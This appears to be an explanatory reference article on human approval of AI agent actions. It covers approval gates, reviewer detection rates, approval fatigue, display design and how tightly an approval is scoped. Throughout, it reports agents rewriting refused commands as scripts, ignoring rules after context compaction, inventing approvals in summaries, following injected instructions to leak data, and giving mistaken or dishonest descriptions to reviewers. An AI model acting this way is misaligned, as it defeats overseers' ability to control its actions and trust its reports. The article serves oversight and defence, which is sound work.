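# Human approval of AI agent actions: how the number of reviewers, their roles, the timing of review and reversibility determine its strength

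## What does it mean for a person to approve an AI agent's action?

Human approval of AI agent actions is a safety measure in which software holds an agent's proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. Developers use it for shell commands, payments, outgoing emails and database changes. The person who decides is the reviewer, and the point at which the software waits is an approval gate. Two products can each have a gate and a reviewer and still differ greatly in how much harm they prevent.

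A language model alone takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets the model's output change something outside it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent system into the model, the environment it acts on, the user or institution that delegates authority to it, and the harness. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that assembles its input, lists the available tools, handles credentials and carries out the actions the model proposes.

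The model proposes an action by making a tool call. A developer describes each tool's name, purpose and arguments to the model, which then emits a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own. Other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, and the model's next request builds on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both reading and writing as agent actions, so looking up a customer is an action just as deleting one is. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share of tools that act on things.

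### One deletion, from proposal to execution

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete the records of customers who have been inactive for seven years. The model first requests a read, and the harness returns the column names of the customer table. The model then requests the deletion of every row in `customers` with a `last_login` earlier than October 2019. At this point every record still exists. The request is a few lines of text in the harness's memory, and holding it there only delays the task.

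The harness now checks the request against standing rules, which are decisions somebody made in advance about whole classes of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has deny, ask and allow rules, which it checks in that order, applying the first match. Developers can also add a hook, a script that runs before the tool and can block the call, and write a function that asks a person about anything the rules don't settle. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this as a general pattern in which the system blocks dangerous actions, allows harmless ones and sends the rest to a human.

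Suppose an ask rule matches and the request appears on an administrator's screen. If she allows it, the harness sends the command to the database, the database deletes the rows, and the model receives a result such as "41,212 rows deleted". If she refuses, the model receives the refusal as its result and continues. She should refuse this request, because customers who order by telephone never log in, so the condition matches people who bought something last week. No syntax check would have stopped the request, because it is well formed.

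The deletion can also be held at places other than the harness. Surapani and colleagues list six, from a guard right beside the model to the database's access control. Software near the model has access to the user's instruction and the steps that led to the request, but an agent can bypass it by reaching the database another way. The database is on every path, but it receives only a valid command from an account with permission to delete. They therefore recommend controls at more than one layer. A University of Vermont support page on Claude Code similarly distinguishes permission rules, which the program evaluates before a tool runs, from a sandbox, where the operating system blocks forbidden file access by a command and everything the command starts.

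A product's maker largely decides how much of this approval machinery to include. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require this or mandate any particular way for the human to take part.

### In, on and out of the loop

People use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person and a machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where an operator guards against unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where people label data and give feedback. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, clear up most of the confusion with a distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing.

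With a human in the loop, the deletion waits until somebody allows it, whereas with a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless somebody steps in. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. A veto window, say ten minutes in which the administrator may cancel the deletion before it runs, can look just like an approval step on her screen, but it makes her a switch because the deletion runs if she doesn't respond. If she is in a meeting for those ten minutes, the deletion goes ahead, while an approval step would have held it until she allowed it.

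A person who receives a nightly list of deletions is out of the loop for those deletions. Baum and Laux would class regular log review as a delayed form of on-the-loop control because the reviewer can still change what the system does later, but they also place the review after the decision. The list may still prompt someone to retrieve a backup, if one exists.

Products combine these positions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation. In escalation, the agent runs freely until a risk signal (sensitive data, an irreversible operation, low confidence) stops it and brings in a person.

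A mandatory sign-off shows only that someone clicked to approve an action, not that they paid attention to it. Under Baum and Laux's definition, it keeps a person in the loop even when it becomes routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a sign-off given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. That goes a little far, since a bored reviewer may still catch a glaring error.

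### Why "ask first" in the prompt is weaker than a gate

The simplest substitute for an approval gate is an instruction telling the agent to ask before it deletes anything. The person is then asked only if the model generates the question. Anthropic explains in the Claude Code documentation that instruction files give the model context that shapes what it tries to do but does not change what the software allows. Anthropic recommends a hook for users who must block an action whatever the model decides.

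Models follow clear instructions about when to ask very well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies that settled whether to act or ask. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of case was between 97.3% and 100%, and every error was an unnecessary question. The paper also tested ten models without such policies on 48 ambiguous scenarios, first as proposed actions to judge and then as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked the user less often when carrying out the task, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The task version hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the drop has several possible causes and doesn't show that models disobey instructions to ask. It is still a reason not to rely on models to check with the user when they haven't been told to.

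A clear instruction can also disappear. Long-running agents accumulate more text than the model can take in, so the harness compacts it, replacing older history with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, then a run of harmless tasks, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Of the nine rules tested, the one closest to the customer records case was a ban on destructive commands against a production database, for which violations rose by 14 percentage points. For arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, they rose by 33 to 67 points, probably because models tend to avoid destroying production data even without a rule. Chen used very short summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the length limit was raised from 15 words to 300.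 The problem did not arise when the rule was in a system message that the harness always preserves, so operators can prevent it if they know where their instruction is stored.

Summaries can also add permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), two small open-weight models wrote summaries during synthetic tasks. AI readers confirmed an unsupported permission in only 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. In the development runs, eight of nine such sentences either extended an approval to delete one record to other records or described a pending request as approved. Replacing the false approvals with neutral filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but Chu chose this analysis after seeing the data. A later set gave a weaker result, with a drop from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

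A gate in separate software avoids these failures because it checks the delete request when the request arrives, whatever the model's notes contain. Surapani and colleagues require an independent control, outside prompts and training, that can deny or alter the call. Every path to the database must still go through the gate.

### Strength, and a formula for what remains

The strength of an approval arrangement is the harm it prevents for a given amount of delay and number of false refusals. Preventing harm is not enough, because a reviewer who refused everything would prevent all harm but make the agent useless. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, a reviewer who refuses half of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones stops five harmful actions and about fifty harmless ones. At twenty seconds per decision, the review takes her about five and a half hours.

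For the harm side, a short formula keeps the parts separate:

**residual harm = (1 − g·d·e)(1 − q·r)**

| Symbol | Meaning | In the deletion example |
|---|---|---|
| g, coverage | Share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer before they run | Does the ask rule also catch a script that deletes rows? |
| d, detection rate | Share of harmful actions put to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses | Does the administrator notice `last_login`? |
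| e, enforcement | Chance that a refusal actually stops the action | Does the command stay blocked? |
| q, later detection | Chance that somebody notices the harm while it is still possible to undo it | Does a telephone customer complain before the backup expires? |
| r, recoverable share | Part of the harm that people can undo after noticing in time | How much does the backup restore? |

The product g·d·e is the share of harm that review prevents, so the first bracket is the share that gets past it. People later undo a share q·r of the harm that gets past review, and the second bracket is the share they fail to undo. The formula leaves out the false refusal rate, f, because false refusals are a drawback of review, not part of the remaining harm.

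Suppose every harmful action reaches the reviewer and every refusal holds (g = e = 1), and the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions (d = 0.5, an illustrative value, not a measured rate). If the deletion is irreversible, r is 0 and half of the harm remains. If there is a backup, with q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, then q·r is 0.72, the second bracket is 0.28, and the residual harm is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. With the backup but no reviewer, 0.28 of the harm remains, which is less than the 0.5 that remains with the reviewer but no backup. Coverage also limits how much harm review can prevent. If g = 0.6, even a perfect reviewer lets through 0.4 of the harm, because she never sees those actions.

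This simplified model is the reference's own, and no published study supports it. It assumes that the agent does not retry a refused action in another form, but an agent whose delete command is refused might write a script with the same effect. If a gate stops 90% of harmful attempts and the agent makes up to three independent attempts, the gate stops all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

The model also treats the factors as independent, which there is good reason to doubt when the reviewers are human. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, without checking other evidence. Both lower d, and fatigue also makes d depend on g. If raising coverage from 0.6 to 1 floods the administrator with requests and her detection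 rate falls from 0.8 to 0.48, the product stays at 0.48 despite the extra prompts. Later detection may also depend on d, since an error subtle enough to get past a reviewer is likely to be hard to notice afterwards.

The number of reviewers, their roles, the timing of review and reversibility all affect these numbers. Adding reviewers mainly affects d, but it also affects f and delay, because another reader may object to a sound action too. Reviewers' roles affect d through what they know (a database administrator is more likely than a sales manager to catch a problem with that column) and e through their authority, since a refusal that a hurried colleague can override may not stop the action. Review before execution works through g, d and e, while review afterwards can only raise q. Reversibility sets r, and it also affects q by determining how long anyone has to notice a mistake. If the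 company had its agent move old customers to an archive table for ninety days instead of deleting them, r would go from near 0 to near 1 for most of the harm, even with the same administrator reading the same request.

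## How often does a single human reviewer stop a harmful action?

Usually, the user who gives the agent its task also approves its actions, one prompt at a time. The largest measurement of how well this works comes from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Previously, Claude Code asked users by default before running commands or modifying files. In auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block each action instead. Anthropic measured both to learn whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user.

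### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

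Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already handled 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' overall refusal rate gives a d of about 0.14 in the formula, so even with full coverage and perfect enforcement, about 86% of the harm from irreversible actions would remain.

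The 13.6% figure may be too low for engineers whose production database is at stake, since they may well read more carefully than testers who had no code of their own to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, so the figure may be too high for subtle errors. Many real mistakes are well formed and plausible, like the `last_login` deletion.

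Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can learn little about individuals from the average. A careful seventh of the testers might refuse nearly every such command, or every tester might have a one-in-seven chance of refusing each one. Finding the careful people could help a company only in the first case.

The fall from 17% to 5% has the same limit, because it compares different people. If the position of the swapped prompt was random, the fall is good evidence that reviewers get worse as prompts pile up. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the position or how many testers saw the command late. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so if late swaps went mostly to them, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

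The company also had a decision to justify. It published the result in the announcement without listing the commands or reporting how often testers refused harmless ones. The missing rate matters because some people occasionally refuse things for no good reason. If testers refused 3% of prompts regardless of content, about 32 of the 143 refusals would have happened anyway. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the true rate would have to be much higher than 14% for review to provide reliable protection.

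Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious about the comparison. It called switching to a classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August study measured how people ordinarily respond to approval prompts, so it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would do.

### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

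Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them.

A reviewer's approval rate does not show what share of harmful actions she stops. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and she approves 970 and refuses 30, an approval rate of 97%. If the 30 include all ten harmful requests, her detection rate is 100%. If she picked the 30 at random, she would stop 0.3 of the ten on average, a detection rate of 3%. The approval rate alone would prove that she missed harmful requests only if more than 3% of requests were harmful, because 30 refusals could not then cover them all. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve everything they are shown.

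A vendor can also mistake repeated approvals for growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A user who has clicked "allow" many times hasn't necessarily asked for later actions to be approved automatically.

### Users who remove the prompts

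As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete or upload files. It is unclear from Anthropic's post whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who has such a rule has a dangerously broad one.

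The company also reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure groups users who may have clicked once with users who chose a setting that removes the reviewer. Bypass mode is on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, which is a better guide to how often nobody is reviewing.

All of this lowers coverage, g, regardless of how carefully anyone reviews. If harmful actions were spread evenly over sessions, bypass mode alone would cut g to 0.75. With d at 0.136, review would then prevent about 10% of the harm. Actual coverage is probably lower, because the allow rules remove more prompts and people who leave an agent running for hours have the most reason to turn prompts off.

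*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents and attributes the damage partly to inadequate user review in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports fall into both groups. Users don't file reports about unattended sessions that go well, so these counts don't measure the risk of automatic approval per session.

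### Detection rates in other experiments

People do much better when unwanted actions are frequent and the prompt describes them plainly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went too far and only 5.9% of those the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

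The 59.6% refusal rate is an average over very different actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was away. Without the airport call, the refusal rate is about 68%. But 12 participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Yan measured departures from the task rather than harm, and a participant who wanted the $12 travel insurance made no mistake by approving it.

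Code is harder to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks and a coding agent that edited the file directly, so they reviewed changes after the agent had made them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have checked the code properly.

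The lowest rate comes from people using an agent that an attacker had already compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants each completed three tasks, all containing an attack. In a hiring task, for instance, a hidden note in an applicant's CV distorted the agent's ranking of the candidates. When participants saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual, and 2.7% could describe what had happened. The share who noticed something was 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work.

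These figures come from survey answers rather than counts of refusals. A participant might have rejected a bad recommendation without suspecting an attack, or noticed something odd and gone along with it. The paper also gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, roughly 100 people per warning condition in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The differences between the warnings are therefore less reliable than the finding that rates were generally low.

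| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the bad cases were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shell commands, before they ran | One per session | 13.6% refused |
| Yan | Everyday actions in plain language, before they ran | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% refused |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code the agent had already written | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% fixed |
| Li and colleagues | Work by a compromised agent | Every task | 8.6% noticed something; 20–25% with stronger warnings |

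The rarity of attacks can't alone explain why the rates differ, because the lowest rate comes from the experiment with an attack in every task. The visibility of the evidence seems to matter at least as much. Yan's participants could read the amount or the recipient in the request, while participants in the hiring task would have had to go back to the CVs and look for text that an attacker had hidden. The testers with the dangerous command don't fit this explanation well, since the evidence was on the screen and most still approved the command.

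### Why reviewers miss what is in front of them

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, would produce the fall from 17% to 5%. To see whether it happens over months of real work, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting acceptance) from coding agents. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of the reviewers' histories to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last. The proposals had not become shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

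Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, and developers updated the agents during those months. If the updates improved the code, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that backlogs were growing. A reviewer who approves 37% of proposals is also not approving them automatically.

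Habituation also can't explain most of the misses in the 1,053-tester study, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's simulation, participants who had a model handle eight of the 18 prompts refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than those who handled all 18 themselves. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, but the result suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful.

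Rarity also makes harmful actions harder to catch, even for a fresh reviewer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research in which people watching for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch goes on. Part of the reason is that when unwanted actions are rare, a larger share of refusals are mistaken. With Yan's mix of 7 unrequested actions and 11 required ones, reviewers made about 4 correct refusals for every 0.6 mistaken ones. If they refused each kind of action at the same rate but only one action in 100 was unwanted, they would make about 0.6 correct refusals for every 5.8 mistaken ones. A reviewer who learns that nine in ten of her refusals were wrong has reason to refuse less readily, which lets more harmful actions through.

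Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell harmful requests from harmless ones) from her criterion (how suspicious she must be before she refuses). When harmful requests are rare, her criterion can shift even if her sensitivity stays the same. A rest break may relieve her fatigue, but harmful requests will still be rare when she returns.

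*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the effects of automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong output. Its example from the British Post Office shows how strong the second effect can be. Managers relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution, although a software fault was far more likely than theft by hundreds of them. An approval prompt invites both errors because the agent has already proposed the command and no alarm accompanies it. A passing check had a similar effect on the Python programmers, many of whom took it as sufficient despite knowing its limits.

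Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user must pursue her own goal while judging the safety of each step, so the two tasks compete for her attention. In the compromised-agent study, only 24% of participants recalled the opening disclaimer, and one said they had been focused on solving the problem. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

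In the experiment, participants who resolved a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, but they also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Reviewers have little time to do that when permission prompts interrupt other work and they are expected to answer in seconds.

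### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

A reviewer must also know enough to recognise a bad action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, though both groups are tiny. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents erodes this skill.

They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, but must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when practice matters most. They argue that people who delegate coding or analysis to agents spend less time gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, the skills they need to judge the agent's next request. On this account, d falls over months and years, and rest does not reverse the decline.

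The paper is a position paper and contains no experiment of its own. Its most relevant evidence is that experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that skilled people take shortcuts, but not that they used to review better. The evidence of decline comes mostly from other activities: loss of skill among users of other automated systems, weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI, and reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It is reasonable to infer that approving an agent's actions has the same effect, but the essay study did not measure approval gates.

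Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between participants' experience with agents and the defects they resolved. If using agents weakened people's oversight, those who used them most should have caught fewer defects. However, with 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and heavy users may have started out more skilled. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for a year, plant known errors in their work, and compare them with people who kept doing the task by hand.

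Mitchell and colleagues also speculate that reviewer fatigue could affect training. Developers use approvals and ratings to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Those summaries would weaken review further. They report no case of this feedback loop.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs help but don't solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong, can raise trust when it shouldn't, and still needs an alert reader. Their argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it supports combining better tools with shorter sessions, not rejecting tools. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They point out that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight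 when people prefer agreeable answers to ones that make them think.

The remaining objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines give users results to evaluate, whereas agents take actions that users must authorise partway through a longer plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to form stable habits. In the experiment with silent defects, participants resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions had fared. This suggests that people can adapt when they get feedback, though practice with the tasks may account for some of the gain.

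A visible failure had a much shorter effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants in the second round had also been told what they had missed, whereas a user who approves a bad command usually hears nothing until the damage surfaces, and by then may not connect it with the approval prompt.

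## What must a reviewer see, and what exactly does an approval cover?

A reviewer can judge an action only by what the prompt shows her or what she looks up herself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user tells an agent to check supplier invoices against the company's accounts and send the outside auditor only the totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The transfer breaks the user's instruction only because the file's contents came from the raw invoices, which the prompt doesn't show.

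Suppose instead that `report.csv` holds only totals, but the prompt is identical. A reviewer who relies only on the prompt will refuse the two requests equally often, so her detection rate, d, equals her false refusal rate, f. Adding reviewers who see the same prompt can't change that. If each refuses 10% of such requests at random and one refusal is enough to stop the action, two reviewers stop 19% of the forbidden transfers and 19% of the legitimate ones. Ten reviewers stop 65% of both. To tell the two requests apart, somebody has to open the file or find out how the agent made it.

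Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

### Four displays of the same requests

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the display matters by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and giving each one of four displays. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

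| Display | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact request | The description and the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | All of that, the user's original instruction, and every earlier event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
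| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the consequence display quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the logged events that support this. The display doesn't label the transfer a violation, so she still has to check it against the restriction.

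Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Reorganising the same facts may have helped further, but the evidence for that is weak. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence display. After adjustment for task type and similar differences, the estimated reduction is 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The researchers also didn't preregister the analysis (publicly commit to it before seeing the data), and they call it exploratory.

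The plain prompt may look worse here than it would for a user supervising her own agent, because neither of the first two displays included the user's restriction. A user who typed "summary totals only" an hour ago may remember it, but a colleague approving on her behalf needs to see it on the screen.

The better displays also made the work harder. Participants' workload ratings on a standard scale rose from 27.3 with the plain prompt to 43.0 with the consequence display, and they refused more harmless requests. If an agent made 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the experiment's rates held, a reviewer using the plain prompt would stop an average of 4.5 harmful requests and about 82 harmless ones, taking four and a half hours at the median speed. With the consequence display, she would stop 7.6 harmful and about 140 harmless requests in just over nine hours. The rates probably wouldn't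 hold, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people refuse less readily when harmful requests are rare.

The consequence display didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence display. A single sentence may be too short to explain that the agent made a file from a second file, which it had made from a third.

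The participants also saw only correct statements. In real use, a monitoring program has to work out where each file came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, the program recognised 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones, and only 51 of those 80 when its record of events was incomplete. A reviewer who trusts the display will probably approve many of the violations the program misses. Hossain and colleagues propose testing whether people notice a wrong statement, but haven't done so yet.

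### Commands that hide their effects

Coding agents usually show the reviewer a command, which can be as uninformative as a file name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports from public sources, mostly GitHub issues, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Such prompts contributed to the problems in 31 of them. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, while the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. The reports can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur, but they show how an honest, attentive reviewer can approve something harmful.

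The command `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but anyone who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. Similarly, `cargo build` compiles a program written in Rust, but it also runs build scripts from outside packages that the program uses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that a malicious package could use such a script to read the key with which the user logs in to other machines, and the approval prompt would still show only `cargo build`.

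Long commands cause the opposite problem. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, it asked her to approve a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. The script's only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one file, which anybody could have judged if the prompt had shown it.

The researchers built a filesystem, YoloFS, that observes what a command does to files. If the build script tries to read the login key, YoloFS blocks the attempt and asks the user whether the script may read that file. She can answer without knowing any Rust. YoloFS works only for files, so for a payment or an email, the display needs facts from the program that will send the money or the message.

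Better displays remove only one cause of missed harm. Most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a plainly dangerous command they could read in full.

### When a clearer display misleads

A display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge finished answers from a web-browsing agent. Each person judged four answers with an existing display and four with a new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The existing display was a long list of the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence.

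When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught no more errors with the new one. Their accuracy was higher because they rejected two fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 with the new display, up from 3.64 with the old one.

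The checklist probably caused some of this false confidence. The researchers based it on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside that requirement. In an earlier study in the same paper, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

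An approval prompt should take its facts from the request that the software will carry out. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) call this trusted rendering. Code that the agent can't alter produces everything on the screen from that request, except for one area labelled as the agent's explanation. Hossain and colleagues built their consequence display on the same principle. Trusted rendering prevents an agent's mistaken or dishonest description from being presented as fact, though the display code can still have errors.

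### What a click on "approve" covers

Even when the display is accurate, an approval must specify which action it covers, with which arguments, on which data, and for how long. Surapani and colleagues describe an authorised tool call in similar terms, adding who delegated the authority and what evidence is available for a later audit. They argue that software should decide separately whether to allow each action, because a broad permission at the start of a task covers actions that nobody has considered.

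Many products leave the scope of an approval vague. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, describes a common style of prompt, borrowed from mobile phones, that offers "Always", "Once" or "Never". "Always" has no end date, and its breadth depends on how the software groups actions. When Codex asked to replace one word in a file, its prompt included an option not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option with only this edit in mind would also have permitted later edits to other files.

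Even an approval for a single use may cover less than the reviewer thinks. If the software records only that she approved `python3 setup.py`, the agent can rewrite the script before running it, and the command will still match. The contents of `report.csv` can change in the same way. For an approval to cover a file's contents, the software has to record them when the reviewer approves. For the deletion of old customer records, it could store the list of rows that the administrator saw. Otherwise her approval covers any rows that match the deletion condition when the command runs, including those a nightly import has just added.

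### How software ties an approval to one purchase

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, describes a hypothetical employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery after seeing the supplier, quantity and maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. If the software has stored only "purchase approved", the larger order goes through.

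The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a specification for purchases by agents that prevents this. Suppose the first order was for ten machines and the revised one is for fourteen. Under the procedure in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The seller's system sends the agent a signed offer with the exact contents of the order, including the ten machines.
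2. The agent passes the offer to a separate program, which shows it to the employee. AP2 requires this program to be ordinary code with no language model in it.
3. The employee approves, and the program creates a signed approval that contains a hash of the offer. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one.
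4. The agent sends the approval to the seller, whose system compares the hash in it with the hash of the order it is about to fill. If they match, the purchase can continue.
5. If the agent has switched to fourteen machines, there is a new offer with a new hash. The old approval doesn't match, so the seller's system returns an error, and the agent has to go back to the employee.

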